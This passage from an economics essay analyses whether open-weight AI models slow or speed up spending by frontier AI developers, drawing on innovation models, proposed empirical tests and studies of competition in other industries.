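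In a simple example, a leader earns 100 a year, a laggard earns nothing, and two level firms earn 40 each if they compete softly or 5 each if they compete hard. A level firm that pulls ahead gains 60 a year under soft competition and 95 under hard competition, so tougher competition gives it more reason to do research. This is the escape-competition effect. A laggard that draws level gains 40 under soft competition and only 5 under hard competition, so tougher competition discourages it from trying to catch up. This is the Schumpeterian effect again, but here it applies only to the firm that is behind.

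Meanwhile, the industry's total profit when the firms are level has fallen from 80 to 10. A developer's profits can collapse while its incentive to get ahead grows by more than half, so this example is the best theoretical support for the reply.

The example assumes that a lead lasts as long as it did before. Suppose a lead lasts 12 months, and taking it is worth 60 under soft competition and 95 under hard competition. If an open-weight model catches up with the leader after eight months, taking the lead is worth 95 × 8/12, or about 63, so the firm still has slightly more reason to race than under soft competition. If the open model catches up after seven months, taking the lead is worth about 55, and the firm has less reason to race. The firm's incentive falls below its level under soft competition when the lead lasts less than 60/95, or about 63 percent, of its former length.

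In the full 2005 model, Aghion and colleagues let firms choose how much research to do. Research that costs n²/2 brings success at a rate of n a year. A laggard also catches up without spending anything, at a rate h, by copying the leader. The research rate n of each level firm then satisfies:

n²/2 + (r + h)n = π₁ − π₀

The right-hand side is the leader's profit minus a level firm's profit, which is 60 or 95 in the example. Free copying adds to the discount rate, so it affects a firm's decision the same way impatience does.

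The laggard's research can also end a lead, but it doesn't appear in the equation. A laggard researches hard only when being behind hurts its profits, and the prospect of that loss gives level firms an additional reason to pull ahead, which exactly cancels the effect of the shorter lead. Whether a shorter lead discourages research therefore depends on what ends it. An open-weight model that matches the leader lets every laggard catch up for free, so it counts as a case of h.

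The table below applies the model's formulas to the profits in the example, assuming no discounting and a leader that keeps half the industry's revenue as profit. In this model the leader does no research, because if it took another step its rival would automatically gain one too. The frontier therefore advances only when two firms are level and one pulls ahead.

| Competition between level firms | Free copying, rate per year | Research success of each level firm, rate per year | Share of time the firms are level | Frontier advances per year |
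|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft (40 each) | 0 | 0.77 | 24% | 0.37 |
| Hard (5 each) | 0 | 0.97 | 18% | 0.35 |
| Hard | 0.25 | 0.76 | 26% | 0.39 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.40 | 57% | 0.46 |
| Hard | 3 | 0.15 | 91% | 0.28 |

When firms are level, harder competition raises each one's research by about a quarter. Free copying that arrives once in four years on average is enough to cancel that increase. But the frontier then advances faster than before, because copying keeps the firms level more of the time, and a lagging firm's research only closes the gap. When copying arrives once a year on average, each level firm does about half as much research as under soft competition, yet the frontier still advances about a fifth faster. Only very fast copying slows the frontier. An open release could therefore reduce each leading developer's research without slowing the field.

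The step-by-step manuscript reaches the same conclusion in a more general setting, where leads can be any length and leaders do research. A little imitation almost always speeds growth, except when competition is already close to its maximum. Growth falls toward zero as imitation becomes very easy. Aghion and colleagues also mention a 1991 model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray whose setup resembles a closed leader with open models behind it. One dominant firm adopts innovations, and the newest technology spreads to a fringe of small competitors at a rate the firm can't control. Faster spread sometimes makes the dominant firm innovate sooner, to get further ahead of the fringe.

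### The inverted U

The 2005 model is best known for its upside-down U, in which the average rate of innovation first rises and then falls as competition gets tougher.

When competition is soft, level firms earn comfortable profits and have little reason to pull ahead, so most industries are level most of the time. Tougher competition then mainly affects level firms, which do more research. When competition is already hard, one of the level firms soon pulls ahead, and the other sees little to gain from catching up. Most industries then have a leader and a discouraged laggard, and still tougher competition discourages the laggard further. The first two rows of the table above are on the falling side of the curve: each level firm does more research, but the industry advances slightly more slowly because it is level less often.

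Even in theory, the shape of the curve depends on the model's assumptions. Griffith and Van Reenen describe an extension by Aamir Hashmi that allows gaps of more than one step. In it, competition can raise innovation, lower it or do each in turn, depending on how close the firms' technologies are. In another extension, which they credit to Pilar Beneito and colleagues, laggards that fear bankruptcy innovate to survive, which offsets some of the discouragement. Studies of other industries have tested the curve with mixed results, and using it to predict the effect of open models on AI requires knowing where on it the industry stands. The industry would be on the rising side if closed developers had similar technology and good margins, and on the falling side if there were a single leader and its followers were discouraged.

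### Why a few firms keep spending at the top

The step-by-step models assume that two firms stay in the industry whatever happens to profits. If firms can leave, tougher competition can also reduce research by reducing the number of firms doing it. Griffith and Van Reenen quote Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz's 1980 summary, "ex post competition drives out ex ante competition". When firms must pay for research before entering a market, fewer enter if they expect competition afterward to keep them from recovering the cost.

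In papers from the 1980s, Avner Shaked and John Sutton asked why some industries keep a handful of large firms however big the market gets, a question Sutton also took up in his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*. A sunk cost is one that a firm can't recover by leaving. In some industries the main sunk cost is a plant of a certain size, so a bigger market has room for more plants. In others, buyers will pay for a better product, so firms respond to a bigger market by spending more to improve theirs, which leaves no room for newcomers. Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost because firms choose how large it is.

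In a simple version of this argument, N equal firms in a market with sales of S each earn S/N² before fixed costs. If the fixed cost is always $1 billion, a $9 billion market supports three firms and a $90 billion market supports nine. If firms can instead spend more to raise quality, and each 1 percent gain in quality takes about 2.7 percent more money, three firms survive in both markets, but each spends $1 billion in the smaller and $10 billion in the larger.

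If AI works like this, an open release changes how much the leading developers spend but has little effect on how many of them there are. Their spending depends on how much buyers pay for the best answers. If free models take half of a $90 billion market from the three leading developers, each spends $5 billion instead of $10 billion, and none leaves the market. If free models draw in new users, some of whom then pay for something better, the leading developers spend more.

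The theory depends on better quality raising fixed costs much more than the cost of each unit sold. The best firms can then charge prices so low, relative to their quality, that nobody wants a lesser product. AI meets this condition only partly, because training is a fixed cost but a larger model usually also needs more chip time for every answer. If serving costs rise steeply with quality, cheaper and weaker models, including those that anyone can download, will keep their buyers.

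### What a free model changes

When an open-weight model is available, no buyer has to accept a worse one. Sellers of models that are no better can charge only about what the open model costs to run, plus whatever buyers will pay for convenience or for a supplier they trust. The theories above suggest that this affects research spending in several ways, some of which can raise it while others cut it.

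Profit falls for every developer whose model is no better than the free one, but that alone doesn't determine what the developer will do. In the step-by-step example, firms that were tied lost seven-eighths of their profit and had more reason to pull ahead. Anyone who argues that falling margins will reduce research spending, as Dean Ball did in his July post, also has to show that the next model will earn less.

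A free model's effect on the return to the next step depends on which developers it matches. If it is one step behind two level closed developers, the step-by-step model predicts no change, since the 2005 setup already assumes that outsiders could compete with the previous technology. If the free model matches them, their profit from staying level drops from 40 toward 5, and their gain from pulling ahead rises. That gain shrinks if the free model also takes customers from whoever leads. If level firms earn 5, a leader must retain at least 65 of its 100 in profit to keep the gain from falling below its original 60.

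For thinner margins to raise research spending, the profit from getting ahead also has to last. Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt argue that competition and patent protection reinforce each other, because competition cuts the profit of firms that stand still while patents protect the profit of a firm that gets ahead. In AI, the lag before free models catch up protects the leader in a similar way. Developers have the most reason to race when free models are good enough to wipe out the followers' profits but can't match the leader for a long time. As that lag gets shorter, free models start to take away the reward for leading as well, which strengthens the claim that they lower the stakes of the race.

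Schumpeter also argued that competition leaves firms with less money to invest, and Nathan Lambert makes a similar argument about open models and closed developers' margins. Griffith and Van Reenen point out that this requires imperfect financial markets, since otherwise a firm with a profitable idea could borrow the money or sell shares. Suppose the next step costs 50. A firm earning 40 a year has to raise 10 from outside, while a firm earning 5 has to raise 45, even though the step is worth more to that firm. Whether it can raise the money depends on whether investors judge it by what the step would earn or by its present profits. A developer backed by a rich parent company or a government may not need outside investors.

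Open release can also make the next advance cheaper to develop. Bessen and Maskin, in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, find that competition and imitation can raise an inventor's expected profit in industries where each invention builds on the last and different firms follow different lines of research. Closed laboratories can read what open developers publish about their methods, so a laboratory that loses some customers to an open release may also need to run fewer experiments.

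### Recent models of AI competition

A few economists and computer scientists have begun to model the AI industry. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an established developer that sets a license fee and decides how much technical information to publish. A second company, the deployer, adapts the developer's model for users and can switch when a competing model arrives in the next period. Openness makes the established developer's model easier to adapt, but it also makes the competitor's model easier to adopt. The deployer's experience with the established model, however, lowers the cost of staying with it.

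When that experience is worth little, the established developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the deployer leave. When it is worth more, the developer keeps the high fee but publishes less, to make leaving harder. When it is worth a great deal, the developer charges a low fee to build up experience that will help it keep the deployer later. A law requiring full openness can therefore backfire, because a developer that can no longer keep the deployer has no reason to offer the low fee.

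Lock-in matters to the question of racing because a closed developer's commercial lead can outlast its technical lead if customers have learned to work with its model. The time until an open model matches it on tests may therefore understate how long the profits last. Low prices can also be an investment in keeping customers, so they need not mean that the product has become interchangeable. But Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying model fixed. The developers in their analysis choose what to charge and what to publish, but not whether to train a better model, so the analysis cannot test the claim that open models calm the race, or the reply to it.

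In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) model a company that chooses the size of its model and the amount of training data, both of which raise quality and cost money, and then how many tokens to sell. Better models command higher prices, so the training budget is an endogenous sunk cost like Sutton's. They estimate that recent growth in training spending exceeds what would maximize profit if the price buyers will pay rises with the logarithm of quality. That growth fits their theory only if the price rises almost in proportion to quality and training is limited by the cost of computing power, not the supply of data.

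The economic model deliberately leaves out competition, so its company is a monopolist. The apparent overspending could therefore be racing, with companies spending more than a monopolist would because rivals are close behind. It could also mean that buyers value quality more than the logarithm implies, or that companies are optimistic about future demand.

Hao and Merrill don't include a free rival in their model, but adding one is simple. Suppose the most any buyer would pay for a batch of tokens is $10 and serving it costs $2. If a free model lowers that maximum to $6, the company's best response is to sell half as many tokens, because the gap between the maximum price and the serving cost has halved. Any improvement that adds a cent to the price of each batch earns half as much, so the company trains a smaller model. This supports the claim that free models calm the race, but only for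 a company with no closed rival of similar quality. A second closed developer would bring back the escape-competition effect, since the free model would also reduce what each developer earned by staying level with the other. Li Gan's race model has several laboratories that choose how hard to push, but it takes the prize as given, so it can't show how a free model changes it. None of these models combines a free rival, several closed developers and a training budget that each developer chooses.

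## What each view predicts and which data could test it

In theory, open models could raise or cut research spending, so choosing between the calming claim and the reply requires evidence. Both describe what happens as the open-weight lag shrinks and everything else stays the same. The table lists testable predictions from each.

| Measure | If open models calm the race | If open models speed it up |
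|---|---|---|
| Spending on frontier training | Falls, or grows more slowly than it would with a longer lag | Grows faster than it would with a longer lag |
| Share of revenue spent on research | Steady or lower, because developers cut research along with income | Higher, because developers spend as much or more out of thinner margins |
| Price premium of the best model | Shrinks even on the newest model | Survives on the newest model and vanishes once an open model matches it |
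| Number of firms training at the frontier | Falls, and the remaining firms don't spend more to compensate | Steady, or falls while each remaining firm spends more |
| Entry and exit | Closed developers give up frontier training and few newcomers replace them | Firms that stop improving drop out, and newcomers build on free weights to compete |
| State spending | Unchanged, unless the claim also covers the strategic prize | Rises, as governments pay to renew a lead that expires sooner |

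Spending on frontier training is the best test because the two views make opposite predictions about it. The price premium can only rule out the reply. If buyers stop paying extra even for the newest model, developers have no lead to sell, and the reply fails. If the premium survives, the calming claim may still be right, since the premium may not last long enough to pay for the next model.

The share of revenue spent on research is easy to misread because it also changes with revenue. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion of its $10 billion revenue on research, under contracts it can't change quickly. If a free model cuts its revenue to $8 billion, the share rises from 50 to 62.5 percent without any extra research. Fast revenue growth can lower the share even when spending rises. Anthropic's computing bill nearly quadrupled in a year but fell from 201 to 55 percent of revenue, according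 to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

The number of firms is weak evidence without data on each firm's spending, because Sutton's theory of sunk costs predicts that only a few firms will survive in both large and small markets. State spending is also ambiguous, because a government might fund frontier training to replace private investment that open models had driven away. Public spending could therefore rise even as competition between companies eased.

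### Why rising total spending settles nothing

Suppose growing demand alone would raise a developer's training budget from $10 billion to $20 billion in a year. Open models could lower the new budget to $16 billion or raise it to $24 billion. Outsiders would see a large increase either way, but they couldn't observe the $20 billion budget they would need for comparison.

Several other causes affect spending at the same time:

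- Customers are buying more AI. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate that a 10 percent price cut raises use by slightly more than 10 percent in the short run, which leaves customers' total spending almost unchanged. If that is right, lower prices explain little of the growth in spending, and better models and new uses explain more.
- Developers believe that larger models will be much more valuable. In Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails, so this belief is partly a reason to race.
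- Investors have supplied a lot of money. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised by Anthropic, of which it still has $131 billion.
- Chips are scarce, so a developer's spending can jump simply because a supplier delivers more of them.
- Developers sign contracts early. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so this year's bill partly reflects last year's expectations.
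- Governments subsidize some developers. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists state-guided investment funds and vouchers for computing power among China's measures.
- Safety problems slow some projects. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, The Indian Express reports, which could look like a calmer race.

The lag also depends on what closed developers do. If they slow down for an unrelated reason, open models catch up and the lag shrinks. A short lag would then coincide with low spending without having caused it.

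Total spending on data centers is also an imperfect measure of the race, because much of the capacity isn't used to develop frontier models. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. Google rents out much of its capacity, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative.

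### Firms that live on model sales

Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax get nearly all their income from AI products. Google, Meta, Alibaba and Tencent also train strong models, but they have large businesses in advertising, shopping, games or cloud computing. All eight operate in the same boom, so comparing the two groups removes some of its effect. Suppose research spending at the standalone developers grows 100 percent a year before open models catch up and 60 percent afterward, while growth at the conglomerates slows from 50 to 40 percent. The standalone developers slowed by 30 percentage points more, which is a difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of depending on model sales.

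Until recently, outsiders had few financial accounts to use. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* explains that the frontier companies were private, part of a larger company, or based somewhere without strong reporting rules. Z.ai and MiniMax then listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic filed its prospectus (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) on October 26. Alphabet and Meta report company-wide research budgets but don't disclose how much goes to frontier models.

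The conglomerates are also a poor control group for Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google have invested in the company, and that they and Microsoft all sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. If Anthropic cut its research, these suppliers would lose sales and might cut their own budgets, so the comparison would understate the effect.

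Taboga makes a similar comparison using share prices. After Kimi K3 came out, Z.ai lost 35 percent and MiniMax 17 percent, while Alibaba and Tencent lost about 1 percent each. This fits the idea that an open release hurts companies without other businesses, although the gap may also arise because AI makes up less of a conglomerate's value. But share prices reflect expected profit, and the two claims differ on what developers do when profit falls. Z.ai and MiniMax also publish their own weights, so they are weak proxies for the closed leaders.

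The calming claim becomes more likely if standalone closed developers slow their research much more than conglomerates do after open models catch up. If they instead speed up relative to the conglomerates, even as their margins fall, the reply becomes more likely. Neither result would show the combined effect of open models on both groups, because the comparison removes any response they share.

### Before and after a surprise release

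Demand and chip supply are much the same the week before and the week after a strong open model appears without warning, so a sudden change in developers' plans is probably a response to the release. DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026 are the obvious cases, but both came out during an earnings season. Taboga adds that chip stocks fell more widely and the war between the United States and Iran re-escalated around K3's release, so he treats the market movements as descriptive rather than as evidence of the release's effect.

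It helps to use many releases, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) compares 23 open releases with 24 closed ones. A rival's closed release also threatens the leader, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of free weights. The paper tracks US bond yields for 15 trading days on either side of each release and finds that they rise around open releases and fall around closed ones.

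The method has limits even for bonds. Each window covers 31 trading days, and the 47 releases fall within roughly 700 trading days, so an average day is in about two windows. To separate the effects of overlapping releases, Björkegren's regression assumes that they add up. He also assumes that release dates are unrelated to other news that moves yields. Closed models tend to be closer to the frontier, so some of the difference between open and closed releases could come from quality, although he finds no meaningful effect of quality on yields.

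Training budgets, unlike bond yields and share prices, are not public. Anthropic's computing bill for the months after K3 mostly reflects decisions made in 2025, so new contracts are a better measure of its response. The company can cancel its deal to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If a strong open model appears around then, outsiders may see whether Anthropic gives up the capacity, though they won't know whether it wanted the chips to train models or to serve customers.

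A quick product launch is weaker evidence than a new contract. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days of Kimi K3, too soon to have trained it in response. Taboga notes speculation that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve, but finds no public evidence of it. Internal company records would be more useful if they showed when managers approved each training run, how large it was, and whether they changed it after a rival's release. Smaller or later runs after open releases than after equally strong closed ones would favor the claim that open models calm the race. Larger or earlier runs would favor the reply that they intensify it. One or two releases would not be enough to support either conclusion.

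### Training and serving on the same chips

Subtracting the cost of serving customers from a developer's computing bill leaves its spending on research computing, but the final training run that produces a released model is too narrow a measure of that spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that such runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, 12 percent of Z.ai's and 23 percent of MiniMax's. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models took much of the rest. Final runs can also shrink while research spending grows. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI used less computing power in GPT-5's final run than in GPT-4.5's, while its projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

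There is little public data on the split. Epoch AI relies on press reports for OpenAI's total spending, and the Z.ai figure in Denain and Wu omits hardware the company owns. Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's filing that at least 66 percent of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude. The filing doesn't separate those uses or show how Anthropic divides its chips between them and customers. Epoch AI also publishes estimates of how much computing power each developer uses.

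Even exact figures for how a developer splits its computing between research and customers could mislead when chips are scarce. Anthropic says its customers want more than it can supply. If an open model took some of those customers, the company could move the freed chips to research. Its research computing would then rise because it had lost sales, whether or not it had a stronger reason to get ahead. The best comparison would be with the developer's research plan from before the open release, but only the developer has that plan.

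The clearest evidence would come from a period when chips were plentiful. If the lag shortened and research computing then grew more slowly than serving, that would support the calming claim. If developers kept increasing research computing after their sales growth weakened, that would support the reply. Anthropic may provide a case, because its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 45 percent in the third, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. But Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to OpenAI's strong Astra model and users' dislike of recent Claude versions, so closed rivals may matter more than open ones here.

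### Areas where open models have caught up

Open models catch up sooner in some kinds of work than in others, and a large developer sells models for many kinds. Comparing these areas within one company holds its cash, managers and chip supply constant. If the calming claim is right, the developer will put less research into an area once free models approach its own, and won't spend all the savings elsewhere. If the reply is right, the developer will put more research into that area while it still has a lead to extend, or move into harder work where it can still charge a premium.

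Researchers can study prices and usage with public data. OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers reach hundreds of models through one connection, publishes prices and weekly usage rankings. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) combines OpenRouter's prices for 318 models with Epoch AI's database of 3,237 models, and *Demand for LLMs* (2025) uses OpenRouter's lists of top apps to identify which models those apps use. Demirer and colleagues add usage data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and find that no single model dominates every use.

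But it's hard to tell when an open model has caught up. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that closed models tend to handle high-value tasks while open ones handle large volumes of cheaper work. Open models would therefore appear to catch up earlier when measured by tokens than when measured by spending. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than a bank or hospital can, so open models may take longer to win customers elsewhere.

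Research spending by area is harder to find. Developers know what they spend on specialized teams and data, but a general training run can improve coding, writing and medical answers together, so even they may be unable to divide its cost among those areas. Outsiders could use job advertisements or the frequency of specialized releases as rough substitutes. The calming claim would gain support if developers cut research in one area after another as open models arrived, and their total research fell. The reply would gain support if total research held steady or rose because developers kept competing in those areas or moved into new ones.

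### Both claims true of different firms

Opposite responses can cancel out in an average. Suppose that after an open release, two leading developers each add $3 billion to their research budgets and three followers each cut $2 billion. Total research spending doesn't change, so a study of the total would find no effect, even though the calming claim is right about the followers and the reply is right about the leaders.

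This pattern is plausible, because only developers whose models are better than the best free one can still charge for that advantage. Developers could also respond differently depending on their cash reserves. Anthropic's reserves would let it keep spending through a period of thin margins, but a smaller company might have to stop.

To test whether developers' responses to open models depend on their cash and their distance from the best open model, researchers would group developers by both measures before looking at how they responded. Otherwise, they could find a grouping to fit almost any result. Only a few companies train near the frontier, so each group would be small, and an unusual decision by one company could change the result.

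If the leaders sped up while the followers left, the frontier could advance faster even with lower total spending. The followers' exit might offset some of that speedup. In Gan's formula, going from three labs to two while the prize stays at 3B lowers the hurdle from 8.3 to 5.0 percent a month. The leaders' first response to an open release could therefore be stronger than their lasting one, so researchers would have to track them for some time after the followers left.

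## Studies of competition and innovation in other industries

There are only a few frontier AI developers, and they keep most of their research budgets private. Economists who study other industries have more firms and longer records to work with. Most of them measure competition by profit margins and innovation by patents, and both measures make the results hard to apply to open models.

### The British inverted U

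In the same 2005 paper, Aghion and colleagues tested their inverted-U model on data from 1973 to 1994 for 311 companies in 17 industries, all of them companies listed on the London Stock Exchange. For each industry and year, they calculated the average number of patents per firm, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited often. They also calculated each firm's profit margin by subtracting a charge for the cost of capital from operating profit and dividing by sales. Their competition score is one minus the industry's average margin, so a score of 1 means that prices only just cover costs.

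Patenting peaked at a competition score of about 0.95, which corresponds to a margin of about 5 percent and is close to the middle of the sample. The preferred estimates imply that an industry would take out 57 percent more patents if its margin fell from 10 percent to the level at which patenting peaked. If its margin then fell to zero, it would take out 44 percent fewer patents than at the peak.

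Innovation can also affect competition, since a firm with a successful invention may drive out its rivals. To isolate the effect of competition on innovation, Aghion and colleagues used policy changes that had little to do with how inventive an industry was, such as the Thatcher-era privatizations and the opening of the European single market. The curve relating competition to innovation kept its shape. It also did so when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, but that result was not statistically significant, partly because British firms did not have to report their research spending before 1990. The two sides of the AI debate disagree about spending, so the weakness of this result matters more here than it did to the original argument.

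On this curve, a free model that matched the closed ones would push their margins toward zero, where more competition lowers innovation. A weaker free model that only reduced comfortable margins would raise innovation. But it's hard to place an AI developer on the curve. Companies subtract research spending before they report operating profit, so a developer that raises its research budget appears to face more competition. By outside estimates, OpenAI's research spending around GPT-5 exceeded its income after serving costs, so it would probably score above 1 on the competition measure, and the British data stop at 1.

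Industries with more competition also had wider productivity gaps between the best firm and the rest. The inverted U was steeper in industries where firms were close in productivity. Open release of AI models might not widen gaps in this way, because published weights help followers catch up.

### Attempts to reproduce the curve

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, reanalyzed the British data in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, a short report he submitted to a journal in December 2025. The original analysis fitted a quadratic curve, which has to bend back down somewhere even if patenting really levels off. Gelman (2025) instead joined two straight lines with a smooth bend, which can fit either a fall or a plateau. He found a probability of over 99 percent that patenting rises and then falls.

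However, his result, like the original one, depends on assuming that every industry has the same curve. His longer blog post, *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), also lists oddities in the data. Furniture makers have a surprising number of patents, while electricity and gas companies have none for several years and then suddenly many. He still doesn't accept that a weighted patent count measures innovation.

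In *Competition and Innovation*, Aamir Hashmi (2013) repeated the British test on American manufacturers and got a different result. Tougher competition went with slightly less patenting at every level of competition. He attributes the difference to British industries being more neck-and-neck than American ones, so that more of their firms were trying to escape a close rival.

That explanation would be more convincing if Hashmi's 2011 draft hadn't reported a positive relationship and explained it by assuming that American industries were the more neck-and-neck ones. The draft relied on several measures of foreign competition to separate cause from effect, and the published version on exchange rates. The draft's comparison of the two countries' data shows how little the technology gap had to do with it:

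| | British data | American data (2011 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 311 | 7,789 |
| Industries | 17 | 116 |
| Industry-years | 354 | 2,756 |
| Average competition score | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Average technology gap | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The average gap was identical, so the model is flexible enough to fit either result. The competition scores also differ so much that the two countries may hardly overlap on the curve. Hashmi acknowledges that differences in data and samples may explain the conflict.

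More recent studies usually find the inverted U again, with qualifications. Cincera, Ince and Marques Santos (2025) confirm it in a global sample, but its form differs between manufacturing and services and between established firms and entrants. Canêdo Pinheiro and Lage Sousa (2025), in *Is there an inverted-U relationship*, find it in Brazil, but when they group firms into broader sectors, competition simply raises innovation. They also find that spending on physical assets peaks at a lower level of competition than other innovation spending. If that holds in AI, thinner margins would discourage spending on data centers before they discouraged spending on research. This is weak evidence about AI, however, because Brazilian firms mostly buy technology that others have developed, while frontier developers buy machines to develop new technology.

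### Entry near the frontier and far from it

*The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2009) examines how established firms in Britain responded between 1987 and 1993 when foreign companies set up new operations in their industry. More foreign entry was associated with more patenting and faster productivity growth among established firms in industries close to the world's best technology, but not in industries far behind.

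The economists again used policy reforms to argue that entry caused the difference. They reason that a firm near the frontier can keep an entrant out by innovating, so the threat of entry gives it a reason to innovate. A firm far behind expects to lose to the entrant whether or not it innovates, so the threat lowers what it expects to earn from innovating.

This is the best support from outside AI for the idea that open release could speed up the leaders and discourage the followers. The foreign entrants had advanced technology, as the developers of strong open-weight models do. But a British firm that innovated could keep an entrant out, whereas a closed developer can't stop anyone from publishing weights, which stay available afterward. It can only make its next model good enough that customers still prefer to pay for it. If the threat of entry spurs established firms to innovate by giving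 them a chance to win the market back for good, free models would give closed developers a weaker incentive.

### Cheap imports from China

Soon after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, manufacturers in Europe and the United States faced much cheaper rivals and lost profits. Economists disagree about how this affected the manufacturers' research.

Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016), in *Trade induced technical change?*, tracked patents, use of information technology and productivity at firms in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007. They used the removal of import quotas on particular products to isolate the effect of Chinese competition, and found that innovation rose within the firms most exposed to Chinese imports. In an earlier version of the paper, they also reported that workers moved toward the more advanced firms, and that the two changes together explained around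 15 percent of Europe's technological upgrading between 2000 and 2007.

They suggest that firms with falling profits would innovate more because some of their resources are trapped. Suppose a shoe manufacturer employs engineers it can't easily dismiss or move to another company. While shoes sell well, putting those engineers on a new product means giving up profitable output. Once imports have pushed down the price of shoes, that output earns very little, so developing the new product costs the manufacturer less even though it is poorer.

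In the United States, *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) matched three decades of patents to the companies that owned them. Import competition reduced firms' sales, profitability and research spending. After adjusting for other trends in patenting, the study found that patenting also fell in the more exposed sectors. Firms that were initially less profitable suffered more. The 2016 version reports that exposed firms cut research and employment worldwide, so they were not simply moving their laboratories abroad.

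Some of the disagreement may come from mistakes in the European study. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, found coding errors in one of the study's main checks on patents. After they corrected the errors, the link between Chinese competition and patents was no longer statistically significant. In an earlier paper, they noted that patents per firm fell by 94 percent both among the firms most exposed to China and among firms that weren't exposed at all. A fall that large probably reflects gaps in the records for recent years more than a collapse in invention.

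They also object to the original study's use of the logarithm of one plus a firm's patents, a formula that lets economists include firms with no patents. Suppose one firm's patents fall from 100 to 6 and another's from 17 to 1. Both have lost about 94 percent, but the formula gives a fall of 2.67 for the first and 2.20 for the second. If exposed firms started with fewer patents, the formula would make them seem to have done better than the rest even when both groups' patents fell by the same percentage.

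If Campbell and Mau are right, Chinese competition had no clear effect on European patents and reduced American ones, so the European and American results conflict much less. Differences between the firms could explain the remaining gap. Employers in Europe find it harder to dismiss staff, so trapped resources may have been more common there. American firms with thin profits had less to fall back on and may also have been further behind, in which case the tendency of competition to discourage laggards would explain their response.

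The American result is the closest parallel to Nathan Lambert's argument that open models leave closed developers with less money to invest. But the result doesn't show that a lack of money caused firms to cut research, because a firm that expects to earn less from a new product would also cut research, even with plenty of cash. Trapped resources could matter in AI too if a developer that loses customers has contracted for chips that it can't rent out or give up.

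Chinese imports also differ from Kimi K3 in quality. Bloom and colleagues found no effect on innovation when imports came from rich countries, whose products were presumably nearer the frontier. Neither study includes a rival that, like K3, combines a low price with near-frontier quality.

### Intel without AMD, and the hard drive makers

The studies discussed so far compare firms that faced more competition with firms that faced less. In a structural model, economists instead estimate buyers' preferences and firms' costs, then simulate a market that never existed. This makes structural models well suited to measuring racing.

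*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) estimates that competition from AMD slightly slowed Intel's innovation in personal computer processors rather than pushing Intel to race. The paper uses data from 1993 to 2004, when Intel led the market and AMD was its only serious rival. In the paper's simulation without AMD, processor quality improves 4.2 percent faster, so ten years of progress would have taken about nine years and seven months. But buyers would have been worse off by $12 billion a year because Intel would have charged more.

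Goettler and Gordon find that competition has a small effect on innovation, and that the direction of the effect depends on the market. Competition speeds up innovation if buyers care a lot about quality and little about price, or if the market is growing fast. Both conditions seem to fit frontier AI in 2026 better than personal computers around 2000, at least for coding agents, whose users have been paying a large premium for better models. So the study's main estimate supports the claim that open models calm the race, but these conditions suggest that they may speed it up.

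Processors also last for years, so even without a rival, Intel had to make chips good enough that people would replace the ones they already owned. Customers of closed AI developers pay for each answer and don't own the model, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it. A free model could therefore put the same kind of pressure on a closed developer as old chips put on Intel.

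Established hard drive manufacturers were slower than newcomers to adopt a new generation of drives, although they could make it more cheaply and had good reason to be first. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2013), a draft of a paper published in 2017, fits a model to manufacturers' decisions between 1981 and 1998. It attributes at least 51 percent of the delay to cannibalization (Arrow's replacement effect), meaning that a company's new drives would have taken sales from its old ones.

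If an open-weight model already matches what a closed developer sells, the developer has little revenue left to cannibalize by releasing a better model. On Igami's account, open release should therefore bring the next model forward. But this assumes that the new model would earn something for a while, which it wouldn't if open-weight models caught up very quickly.

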